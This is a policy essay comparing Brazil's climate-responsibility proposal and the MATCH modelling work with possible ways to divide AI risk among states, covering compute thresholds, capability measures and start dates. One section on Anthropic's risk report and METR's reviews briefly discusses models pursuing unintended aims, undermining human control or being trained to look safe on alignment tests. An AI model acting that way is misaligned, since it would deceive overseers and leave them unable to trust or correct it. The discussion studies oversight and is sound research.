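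The reviewers' most useful recommendation was to run several climate models on the same emissions, which the secretariat organised in 2002. UNFCCC's *Scientific and methodological assessment of contributions to climate change* (2002) describes two phases. Each research group first had to show that its model could reproduce the results of HadCM3, a large British climate model. It then divided the warming in 2000 among four regions: the rich economies that belonged to the OECD in 1990; eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union; Asia; and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. For the reference case, all groups used carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide emissions since 1890 from the EDGAR database.

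Thirteen groups sent in results. The OECD share ranged from 39% to 47%, and twelve of the thirteen groups put it between 39% and 44%. The results agree closely for models of varying complexity, but the groups were not fully independent. The secretariat had sent every group instructions for building a very simple climate model, and several submitted that model with few changes. The organisers warned against drawing definitive conclusions.

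Participation was also uneven. Only one of the sixteen institutions that presented work at the final meeting, in Bracknell, England, was from a developing country, though scientists from seven developing countries joined the discussion. A month later, when the advisory body met in New Delhi, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, the Group of 77 and China, asked to rename the agenda item. It had the neutral title of the secretariat's report, and the bloc wanted it to refer again to "the proposal by Brazil". The other governments agreed (UNFCCC, 2002).

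### Dividing effects that do not add up

The 2002 meeting also had to deal with the fact that the separate effects of countries' emissions do not add up to their joint effect. More data cannot solve this problem. Each added tonne of carbon dioxide traps less heat than the one before, because the gas already in the air absorbs much of the radiation at the relevant wavelengths. By 2002, an added tonne had about a quarter less effect than at the start of industrialisation.

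An invented example shows the difficulty. Country A raises the concentration from 280 to 330 parts per million, and Country B later raises it from 330 to 380. With the standard logarithmic formula, the two together cause 1.63 watts per square metre of forcing. There are several ways to divide this:

| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country as if it had acted alone | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
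| What would disappear without that country | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| In proportion to the gas added | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| In order of emission | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.63 |

The experts called the second rule the residual method and advised against it, because its results depend on how one groups countries. They also rejected one version of the last approach, the differential method, because it could produce paradoxical results. They could not agree which of the remaining methods to use. Physics determines the 1.63, but it does not determine whether B should benefit from A's gas making B's less potent.

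The disagreement mattered little at the time. When an Australian group applied four methods to the warming up to 1990, no region's share changed by more than half a percentage point. Den Elzen and Schaeffer expected the differences between methods to grow. In their projections, a method that accounts for the order of emissions gives Annex I a considerably higher share later in the 21st century, because developing countries emit most of their carbon dioxide into air that already holds a lot of it.

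### The MATCH group, 2003–2008

Governments asked for further work in 2002, and the next year the United Kingdom, Brazil and Germany organised a meeting that set up the Ad hoc Group for the Modelling and Assessment of Contributions to Climate Change, or MATCH. More than 40 researchers from 14 countries took part. José Miguez of Brazil's government sat on its coordinating committee. The German consultancy Ecofys administered the group under a contract with the British environment ministry. Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom paid for scientists from developing countries to attend. The group's final report, which the British government submitted, appears in the UNFCCC's *Results of the work on scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal* (2008).

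MATCH produced four joint papers. For the first, published in 2005, den Elzen and colleagues from the group ran several simple climate models and varied one setting at a time: the period of emissions, the gases, the measure of climate change, the historical data and the representation of the climate. With their default settings, the OECD countries accounted for about 40% of the warming in 2000, eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union for 14%, Asia for 24%, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East for 22%.

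The estimated share of the industrialised countries therefore fell from 88% in Brazil's 1997 figure for Annex I to 65% in den Elzen and Schaeffer's central estimate. The first two MATCH regions, which cover roughly the same countries, add up to 54%. Better physics explains only part of the fall. Brazil had counted only carbon dioxide from fuel and cement, while den Elzen and Schaeffer added land use and MATCH added methane and nitrous oxide. All of these additions raise the share of developing countries.

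In another joint paper, researchers compared different types of models of land-use emissions in the 1990s. The models' global estimates ranged from a net release of 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon a year to a net uptake of 0.5 billion. The researchers could not reconcile the estimates country by country.

In a 2009 paper, Michael Prather of the University of California and colleagues took a different approach. They traced the warming effect of industrialised countries' emissions from 1990 to 2002 through every step, from human activity to emissions, concentrations and temperature, and added up the possible errors along the way. They ruled out combinations of settings that did not fit measured concentrations and temperatures.

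MATCH's final report puts the resulting uncertainty at ±30%, while Höhne and colleagues put it at ±17%. The first figure comes from the manuscript that Prather's team submitted in November 2007, and Höhne and colleagues cite the version published in 2009, so Prather's team probably lowered the figure during revision. The two figures may also cover slightly different groups of countries, because a footnote in the MATCH report limits the ±30% to Annex I members that also belonged to the OECD. Both figures refer to the absolute warming that these countries caused. MATCH expected the uncertainty in a country's share to be much smaller, since some errors affect all countries equally, but had not worked out how much smaller.

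### Results for 192 countries

The last joint paper, by Höhne and colleagues, was the first in the series to give results for individual countries. They compiled emissions for 192 countries or regions from 1750 onwards, with projections to 2100. For each country they used the best available of six sources, starting with its own reports to the convention, and filled gaps with growth rates from the next best source. They gave each type of data an error range, such as about 5% for recent, officially reported carbon dioxide from energy and industry, and a factor of five for early nitrous oxide from farming.

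Five modelling groups, from Germany, Japan, China, Norway and the United Kingdom, then ran the same emissions through their own models. Four estimated that the three gases had caused between 1.27 and 1.59°C of warming by 2005 (the fifth included other influences on the climate and got 0.8°C). The four estimates were higher than the observed warming of about 0.7°C, mainly because their models left out the cooling effect of airborne particles. Even so, each country's share of the warming was nearly the same in all five models. The largest differences had identifiable causes. For example, the Norwegian model allowed methane's lifetime to change and therefore assigned more of the warming to India, which emits a lot of methane.

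Uncertainty in the emission data affected the shares more than the choice of model did, but the study's design probably exaggerates this difference. The models were similar in structure and mostly tuned to the same temperature record, so they were bound to agree to some extent. The researchers also added up all the high estimates for a country, and all the low ones, as though every error went in the same direction. Höhne and colleagues acknowledge that the models are similar but say the result also holds against more sophisticated ones.

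The poor quality of very old emissions data mattered less than critics of the proposal had feared. About half of all cumulative emissions had occurred after 1980, so even large errors in 19th-century figures had little effect on most countries' totals.

The climate model matters so little that more recent work has done without one. Matthew Jones and colleagues published a dataset in 2023, since updated, that covers national emissions of the same three gases from 1850. They convert methane and nitrous oxide into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide, then multiply cumulative emissions by a fixed amount of warming per tonne. A country's share of warming equals its share of converted cumulative emissions, because the fixed factor cancels out just as S did.

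### Scientific choices and policy choices

The reviewers distinguished between scientific and policy choices in the calculation. Evidence can settle scientific choices, at least in principle, such as which climate model is most realistic or how much coal a country burned in 1920. Höhne and colleagues define a policy choice as one that objective arguments alone cannot settle. The start date, the list of gases and the measure of climate change are all policy choices.

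MATCH concluded that policy choices generally affect the shares more than scientific choices do. In the 2005 paper, counting only fossil carbon dioxide instead of all the gases and land use raised the OECD share by 21 percentage points, far more than switching models did. The choice of gases and sectors drastically changed the shares of about a third of the countries examined. The start date had a moderate effect on many countries, and the measure of climate change on only a few.

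The choice of settings has the largest effect on countries whose timing and mix of emissions differ most from the world average. Examples are the United Kingdom, which industrialised very early, and Brazil, whose emissions come mostly from deforestation and farming. A country close to the average gets about the same share whatever the settings. This probably made agreement harder, because the governments whose shares changed most had the most reason to fight over the settings.

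Land use fits the general conclusion less well. Whether to count land-use emissions is a policy choice, but scientific estimates of their size are very uncertain. Den Elzen and Schaeffer, who included this uncertainty in their model uncertainty, found in 2000 that model uncertainty and methodological choices were about equally important. MATCH's ranking is sound for climate models and for carbon dioxide from fuel, but for a heavily forested country, the choice between two published datasets can matter as much as a political decision.

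The rule for dividing non-linear effects is also hard to classify. The experts discussed it as a technical matter, but they had difficulty choosing a rule partly because the choice raised questions of fairness. MATCH's mandate was to recommend a single method where scientific arguments permitted, and otherwise to present several and explain what each implied.

### Who could do this work for AI?

Two international bodies already assess the science of AI for governments. The UN General Assembly created one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to produce a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel deals only with non-military AI, which excludes some of the uses that worry states most. Its task is also to synthesise existing research, whereas MATCH had to do its own calculations,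 and there is little research on countries' shares of AI risk.

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. About a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty governments nominate advisers. The editions of January 2025 and February 2026 review what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. They sort risks by type, such as misuse or malfunction, and do not divide them among states. Like the UN panel, the report does not recommend policies.

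Either body could ask a separate group to do the calculations, as the climate convention's advisory body did. This need not be a large undertaking. MATCH needed a few interested governments, a small secretariat and travel money for scientists from poorer countries, and it published in ordinary journals. Brazil's direct involvement probably helped, because it gave developing countries less reason to suspect that rich ones were burying the idea.

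The calculation would be much harder for AI. The climate experts considered it essential to check their models against measured concentrations and temperatures, but AI risk has no measured total to check against or divide up. It is also unclear whether the unknown factor would cancel out. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so an error in estimating that effect applies equally to every country, whereas a unit of computing power may add almost no danger in one data centre and a lot in another.

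Each country's share of the risk also depends on how risk rises with AI computing power, of which the United States has about 72% and China about 10%. If risk rises in proportion to computing power, the American share of the two countries' combined risk is 88%. If it rises with the square, because the largest concentrations of hardware produce the most dangerous models, the American share is 98%, and China's falls from 12% to 2%. Climate scientists could show that their equivalent uncertainty hardly mattered. AI experts would first have to find out which relationship is closer to the truth, or leave risk out and give governments an agreed set of figures for chips, training runs and model releases.

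## What to measure: temperature for climate, and candidates for AI risk

Any calculation of countries' contributions needs an indicator, the quantity used to measure them. For climate, the candidates follow the chain from cause to harm. Burning coal releases carbon dioxide, the gas builds up in the air, the added gas warms the surface, and the warming damages crops, coasts and health. Negotiators can assign each country a share of annual emissions, concentration, temperature increase or damage.

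Each step along the chain brings the calculation closer to what people care about and makes it harder. Governments know their recent carbon dioxide emissions from fuel fairly precisely. To calculate concentrations, scientists must also estimate how much gas the oceans and plants absorb, and to calculate temperature, they must estimate how the climate responds. Damage also depends on where people live, how rich they are and what price one puts on a death. Brazil stopped at temperature, about as far as one can go without predicting how societies will cope.

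### Brazil's case for temperature

Brazil's proposal, which the UNFCCC circulated, compared temperature with the other indicators that governments were considering. Brazil accepted that annual emissions are a fair measure of responsibility for city smog or a polluted river. Such pollutants do harm through their concentration, which is proportional to the rate of release because they disappear quickly, whereas carbon dioxide accumulates.

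Brazil's most vivid example was the burning of Kuwait's oil wells in 1991. The fires briefly produced very high daily and monthly emissions, but detailed calculations at the time found a negligible effect on the climate. Measuring emissions only in those months would have made Kuwait look like one of the main contributors to climate change. The example is a good argument against using annual emissions, which Brazil called a "snapshot" of an arbitrary period. But it isn't a reason to prefer temperature to cumulative emissions, because the fires barely affect a total that covers a century.

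Brazil rejected concentrations as the measure because greenhouse gases are "not pollutants in themselves". They do harm through warming, so the harm is not proportional to the amount of gas. The one exception Brazil admitted was harm to species that can adapt to a warmer climate but not to a rapidly warming one. Concentration would be the better indicator of that harm, because in Brazil's model the speed of warming is proportional to the concentration. Brazil still wanted a single number for the whole planet, although it knew that the effects would differ between regions. It argued that sea level and the speed of warming could both be derived from temperature.

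Other delegations had suggested dividing emissions by population, economic output, land area or energy use. Brazil objected that each government would prefer whichever version made its own country look best. Governments would do the same with AI. According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. It has about thirty times as much per person, but only four to five times as much per dollar of economic output. In a negotiation, the United States would probably favour the per-dollar figure and China the per-person one.

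Brazil also objected that all these ratios relate to the causes of emissions rather than their effects, and that temperature made them unnecessary. This objection is less convincing, because one can divide the warming a country has caused by its population just as easily as its emissions. Whether one should is a question of fairness, which choosing an indicator doesn't settle.

### A chain for AI

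The corresponding chain for AI begins with chips, which developers use for training runs. These runs produce models with certain capabilities. Companies and individuals then deploy the models, and some deployments lead to incidents. The last link is the risk of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI.

The AI chain differs from the climate one in two ways. Once carbon dioxide is in the air, physical processes determine the warming that follows, but people can intervene at every link of the AI chain. For example, a developer can train a dangerous model and keep it secure without releasing it, or release it with safeguards that work. The last link of the AI chain is also the probability of something that has never happened, while warming is already under way and can be measured directly.

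Temperature had four properties that made it usable in Brazil's formula. Scientists could measure it, they had an accepted model linking it to emissions, they could divide it among states, and harm rises with it. It did not have all four perfectly, since dividing the warming required an agreed rule for effects that do not add up. The candidates for AI do worse:

| Indicator | Measurable? | Accepted model linking it to the cause? | Divisible among states? | Does harm rise with it? |
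|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an agreed rule | Yes, roughly |
| Chips | Mostly | None needed | Yes, by location or owner | Loosely |
| Training compute | If developers report it | Yes, simple arithmetic | Yes | Loosely |
| Capability | Partly | Approximate | No | Often, depending on safeguards |
| Deployment | From company data | No | By developer or by user | Depends on the use |
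| Incidents | Only if reported | No | Case by case | Yes for small harms |
| Catastrophic risk | No | No | No | Yes, by definition |

Chips are easier to count than 19th-century coal. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chips are harder to locate. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15% of them, although it looked only for large facilities.

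Training compute is one step closer to harm. "Scaling laws" link it to capability by describing the observed tendency of models to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them. These laws are the nearest thing AI has to a climate model, but they are patterns in past results with no established theory behind them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the alternatives researchers have suggested. Algorithms are hard to quantify, and the quality of training data has no standard measure. A model's parameter count is easy to state, but it tends to rise with compute, which is easier to monitor. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the initial training run or to include later refinement and the compute used to run the model.

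Capability would be a better guide to danger if it were easier to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR measure capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. The best public models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours. The researchers also say that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

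Tests for dangerous abilities have further problems. According to Scholefield and colleagues, small changes in a test's wording can significantly change a model's score, and testers cannot anticipate every ability that might cause harm. They also report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but a model that passes may not be able to either.

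Of the candidate measures, capability is the hardest to divide among states. If two states each have a model that can design a pathogen, each has the whole ability, and adding a third such state does not meaningfully reduce the share of the first two. Temperature could be divided because every tonne of gas adds to a common total, but capability has no such total.

Deployment and incidents are closer still to actual harm, but the data are worse. Companies know how much people use their models but rarely publish the figures in comparable form. Incident counts depend on who reports what, so a country with a free press and strict disclosure rules would look more dangerous than a secretive one. The incidents counted are also mostly minor harms, such as fraud and faulty advice, which are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

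### Compute thresholds in treaty proposals

Most people who have drafted AI treaties have chosen training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre all published theirs in 2025. The figures are numbers of arithmetic operations, and the last column gives the speed of the hardware:

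| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Licence or monitoring for hardware above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | not specified | not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ per second |

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Miotti and colleagues' hardware limit corresponds to about 100 of these chips and Aguirre's to about 1,000. Both proposals would also cap hardware speed outright, at the equivalent of about 10,000 and 100,000 chips respectively.

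The strictest ban on training starts at a level a thousand times lower than the most lenient one. Running at 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days and 10²⁷ in almost eight years. The drafters agree on the indicator but not on where the danger begins, which they cannot determine from the indicator itself. The European Union's AI Act adds another threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

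As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any compute threshold must fall over time to keep covering the same dangers. Some drafters want states to review the threshold every year, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to revise it as often as every couple of months. The warming effect of an added tonne of carbon dioxide has changed far more slowly than the compute needed for a given AI capability.

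These proposals use compute thresholds to sort training runs into those that need scrutiny and those that don't, whereas Brazil's formula used temperature to divide a burden proportionally. A threshold works if nearly all dangerous models lie above it, even if most models above it are harmless. Dividing duties in proportion to compute would require assuming that twice the compute means twice the risk. The popularity of compute thresholds is therefore weak evidence that compute would be a fair basis for dividing duties among states.

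### An estimate of risk for one developer

If experts could estimate risk directly, negotiators would not need a proxy. Anthropic, an American company, has tried to do this for its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models it had in mid-2026, includes a long argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument mostly gives likelihoods in words rather than numbers. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned across the board without the company knowing. It bases this claim on several separate lines of evidence, each of which makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach a stronger conclusion is legitimate if they fail for different reasons, but much less so if one blind spot could affect them all.

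Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its report six months earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a post on a personal blog (ai.rud.is, 2026).

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

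The review was fairly brief, and its authors saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The more serious limitation for a treaty is that such an estimate quickly goes out of date. If risk is low mainly because models are not capable enough, it may not stay low for long, since Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

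Even with more access, METR did not produce a precise figure. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that AI would greatly speed up AI research. METR saw extensive non-public data for this work and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

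The reviewers had not always agreed with Anthropic's rating. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low".

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether they simply trained their models to do well on those tests. A treaty based on risk would require estimates for every major developer, including some whose governments would not let foreign reviewers in. It would also require adding those estimates up by country, which can't be done with ratings such as "low".

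### No agreed unit and no published metric

Nobody appears to have published a metric of states' past contributions to AI risk. There are figures for each country's chips and training runs, and there are expert opinions about risk, but no accepted method connects the two.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey had three rounds, in which the experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that such averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

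The survey also had to define a catastrophe, and it used several alternative thresholds, including more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses. Treating these as equally bad values each death at $100,000, far below the values that rich countries use when they assess safety rules. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels on their scale may not be equivalent. A different scale would have given different probabilities, and possibly a different ranking of risks. Climate negotiators argued about how to convert methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent, but they could at least compare the two gases by how much they warm the planet.

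Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assign responsibility by type of actor, not by country. The experts assigned the most to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study's definition of responsibility combines an actor's causal influence with its ability and obligation to act. A calculation of contributions would have to keep these apart, because a regulator can have a duty to prevent a harm it did nothing to cause. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a companion study of large companies, compared the experts' ratings with the risks companies acknowledge and found no apparent relationship. If companies do not acknowledge the risks that experts assign to them, states probably would not either.

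Someone could repeat the survey with countries instead of types of actors, but governments would have little reason to accept the result. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty under which a council of experts would decide when to relax limits by estimating the chance of catastrophe. He expects states to disagree with such a council about which dangers matter most, such as unemployment or rogue AI, and about how cautious to be. They might also see its estimates as a limit on their sovereignty. These objections would be stronger if the council's figures determined how much each state had to pay.

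The lack of a unit does not excuse states from acting. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law obliges them to regulate AI even without certainty or scientific consensus about the threat. But that obligation applies to every state and does not specify how much each should do, which Brazil's formula was meant to determine.

### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Brazil's shares covered only carbon dioxide from fuel and cement, which it called a "sufficiently good proxy" for the whole. The best argument for compute is that it could be a good enough proxy too. An incomplete proxy can still be useful if it tracks the real quantity well and everyone can check it, and compute arguably meets both conditions. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. Chips are physical objects from a small number of manufacturers, so inspectors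 can count them without having to trust a developer's account of its own models.

The indicators further along the chain also give developers more room to manipulate the result. Finke points out that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy whatever condition a treaty set, regardless of its purpose. A company can train a model to look safe in a test, but training can't disguise how many chips the company used. Finke sees a general trade-off between how accurately a condition reflects risk and how easily states can verify it, and compute is easy to verify. Those who defend compute as an "initial filter", in the phrase that Scholefield and colleagues quote, want it only to select the models that experts then examine. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would therefore face an audit and little else.

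Compute, however, is not itself harm, so Brazil's objection to concentrations applies here too. The same number of operations can train a model that predicts the weather or one that breaks into power stations. If duties were based on compute, a developer that used a tenth of its compute for safety tests would owe more than a careless competitor that ran no tests but otherwise used the same amount. As Finke notes, a cap on training compute would not stop AI from getting better, because algorithms and data would keep improving.

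This argument is only moderately strong against thresholds, since the later examination can correct many of the filter's mistakes. It is much stronger against dividing duties in proportion to compute, because a formula has no later examination to correct it. The formula's errors would also affect some states more than others. China has about 12% of the combined computing power of China and the United States, but Finke puts the American lead in models at only around seven months. At the current pace, the time horizon doubles about twice in that period, so the best Chinese models would handle tasks about a quarter as long as the best American ones. Dividing duties in proportion to those lengths would raise China's share to about 21%, though it is doubtful that task lengths can be treated this way. If the danger lies in a state being able to build a catastrophic model at all, and both countries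 reach that point within a year of each other, China's share is closer to half.

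## How far back to count

Every calculation of past contributions needs a start date, the year from which a country's activities count. Scientists can work out how much of an old contribution still has an effect, but whether a state may be held responsible for it is a question of fairness and law. The answer depends largely on when states knew their activities were harmful.

### What is left of an old emission

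Carbon dioxide leaves the air at several rates. Larson, Portmann and colleagues (2019), in *Decadal attribution of historic temperature and ocean heat content change*, divide each tonne into four parts: about 28% with a decay time of 4 years, 28% with 37 years, 22% with 394 years and 22% with 10,000 years. On these figures, 49% of a tonne remains in the air after 50 years and 41% after 100. About 36% of a tonne emitted in 1850 is still there. Less than 2% of a tonne of methane remains after 50 years.

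The ocean keeps some of the heat a gas trapped even after the gas has left the air, so the importance of old emissions depends on the indicator. Larson and colleagues estimated how much each decade's emissions had contributed to conditions in 2017. The last two decades contributed most to surface temperature, while the 1970s and 1980s contributed most to ocean heat, even though the world has emitted more in every decade since. Ocean heat raises the sea level because water expands as it warms. An island state worried about flooding therefore has a physical reason to want an earlier start date than a country worried about heatwaves.

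### The start dates in use

| Start date | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|
| 1750 | Emission datasets begin |
| 1850 | Industrial emissions start to rise noticeably, and records improve |
| 1890 | Regional estimates of methane and nitrous oxide begin |
| 1900 | It gives a period of about a hundred years |
| 1950 | Economies restart after the Second World War |
| 1990 | Governments recognise climate change as an international problem |

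Höhne and colleagues tested start dates of 1750, 1900, 1950 and 1990, and the MATCH group's earlier work started from 1890. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) used 1850 and 1990. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, also counts from 1850, and it published its first report in 1990.

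Only 1990 among these dates relates to what governments knew. The others mostly reflect when records begin or which period is convenient. A state could fairly object to owing more because good coal statistics were available, but the choice among the early dates makes little difference.

### How much the date changes

In the model that Höhne and colleagues used for this comparison, emissions since 1750 had caused 1.36°C of warming by 2005. Subtracting their results for the later start dates shows roughly when the responsible emissions occurred:

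| Period of emissions | Warming in 2005 | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 to 1900 | 0.15°C | 11% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 0.20°C | 15% |
| 1950 to 1990 | 0.65°C | 48% |
| 1990 to 2005 | 0.36°C | 26% |

Moving the start date from 1750 to 1900 removes about a tenth of the warming from the count, while moving it from 1950 to 1990 removes almost two-thirds of what is left. Beynon and colleagues find the same pattern in emissions up to 2024, where the developed countries' share hardly changes with start years before the 1950s but falls quickly as the start year moves past the 1970s.

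The choice of start date has a moderate effect on the shares of large regions. According to the MATCH report that the UNFCCC circulated, moving the date from 1890 to 1990 lowers the OECD's share of warming by 6 percentage points, from about 40%, and raises Asia's by 8, from about 24%. The effect on individual countries can be much larger. Höhne and colleagues calculated shares for 92 countries under four start dates and found that a country's highest share was on average about 1.3 times its lowest, and 2.2 times in the most extreme case. Among the large economies, the United Kingdom, France and Germany benefit most from a late date, while countries whose emissions rose recently and fast, such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, are worse off.

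Beynon and colleagues give the most recent figures for groups of countries. Their emission shares include all greenhouse gases and land use:

| | Since 1850 | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, share of emissions | 49–51% | 36–39% |
| Annex II, share of emissions | 36–39% | 29–32% |
| Annex I, share of warming | 46% | 33% |
| Nine large developing economies, share of emissions | 30% | 40% |
| Low-income countries, share of emissions | 2–3% | 2–4% |

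A later start date moves responsibility from the rich countries to the nine large developing economies that belong to the G20 but not to Annex I, including China, India and Brazil, while the poorest countries' share stays tiny.

Starting the count in 1990 lowers Annex I's share by only about 12 points, even though it leaves out more than half of all emissions. These figures imply that Annex I produced roughly 60% of global emissions before 1990. That share is much lower than most people assume because clearing forests for farmland was the main source of emissions until the mid-20th century.

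The end date can matter too. PBL's *Countries’ contributions to climate change* (2013) puts the developed countries' share at 52% for 1850 to 2010. Experts from developing countries often used a version that stopped in 2000 and left out land use and gases other than carbon dioxide, which raised the share to as much as 80%. In another variant, PBL gave old emissions less weight, because countries that industrialise today can use technology others have already developed. That lowered the share to 48%.

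Governments choose start dates with their own interests in mind. In written comments to the International Court of Justice, the United States (2024) objected to the claim that developed countries' past emissions are the main cause of today's warming. It put Annex I's share of the warming since 1850 at 46% and its share of the additional warming since 1992 at about 30%.

### The argument from ignorance

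The main argument for a late start date is that earlier emitters did not know what they were doing. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody should have to pay for harm that they did not know they were causing and could not reasonably have known about.
2. Before a certain year, emitters did not know that greenhouse gases were causing harmful climate change.
3. Nobody could reasonably have expected them to know.
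4. Therefore nobody should have to pay for emissions before that year.

Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, takes the principle in step 1 from the philosopher Derek Bell. The argument applies to present-day taxpayers indirectly, because they inherit no debt if their predecessors owed nothing.

Step 2 requires a year, and proposals for it span a century and a half. Butt reports that the philosopher Axel Gosseries considered 1840, 1896, 1967, 1990 and 1995. In an earlier analysis, Beynon used 1979, because discussions at the UN General Assembly showed a clear rise in awareness that year. In the International Court of Justice proceedings, Barbados argued that knowledge existed as early as 1856.

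The dates vary so much partly because knowing about climate change means knowing at least three things: that carbon dioxide traps heat, that people emit enough of it to warm the planet, and that the warming does harm. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated how carbon dioxide affects the earth's temperature. But he expected warming to bring better climates and more abundant crops, as he wrote in 1908. The British engineer Guy Callendar argued in 1938 that warming would help farmers in the north and delay the next ice age.

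The United States emphasised these examples in its comments to the Court, submitted before the Court gave its opinion. It argued that a duty to prevent serious harm to other countries' environment begins only when a state is generally aware of the harm or risk, and that theoretical papers by scientists are not enough to establish this awareness. It also argued that early observers could reasonably expect little warming, because the air then held little more carbon dioxide than before industrialisation. On this view, states became aware in the late 1980s. Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland gave similar dates, while Burkina Faso and Vanuatu joined Barbados in arguing for earlier ones. The United States added that the Court did not need to settle the date, since the question before it concerned states' present duties.

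The American argument is convincing for the 19th century. An official who had read Arrhenius in 1900 would have had no reason to burn less coal. The argument is much weaker for the decades after 1960. President Johnson's science advisers warned in 1965 that rising carbon dioxide could change the climate in harmful ways, although a warning from advisers does not amount to general awareness. Nearly half of the warming in the model of Höhne and colleagues came from emissions between 1950 and 1990, so the choice between starting in 1965 and starting in 1988 affects the result far more than the choice between 1750 and 1896.

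### Replies to the argument

Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, works through six replies. The simplest is that everyone has known since about 1990, which is true but does not cover earlier emissions. Another, based on precaution, is that emitters knew well before 1990 that their emissions might be dangerous and should have been careful. Caney accepts that this reaches further back but points out that it gives no clear date. It also seems wrong to hold someone who suspected harm as responsible as someone who knew, and there is no obvious way to decide how much less responsible they should be.

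A different reply is that earlier emitters would have acted the same way even if they had known the consequences. Caney notes that carbon dioxide emissions from fuel and industry grew by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004, compared with 1.1% in the 1990s, although governments by then knew the consequences. He still rejects the reply because it treats people as wrongdoers when they never had the chance to act rightly.

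Butt defends counting emissions made before people knew of the harm. He distinguishes blame from the duty to put something right, and argues that the duty can pass to later generations if it is beyond reasonable doubt that the emitters would have carried on even if they had known. His case depends on a guess about what informed emitters would have done, and the record since 1990 is mixed. World emissions have risen, but Beynon and colleagues show that developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions have been falling since about 1990. Some of that decline had other causes, such as the collapse of Soviet industry. Even so, it is hard to establish beyond reasonable doubt that a better-informed Britain would have burned just as much coal.

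Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays, whether or not they knew they were causing it. Caney considers this unfair to people who could not have known. He imagines someone who unknowingly hurts strangers on the other side of the world by stepping on a particular spot. Making that person pay would be harsh, but less so if each step also benefited them. Caney therefore settles on a limited version, in which people who were excusably ignorant pay for the harm only up to the value of their benefit.

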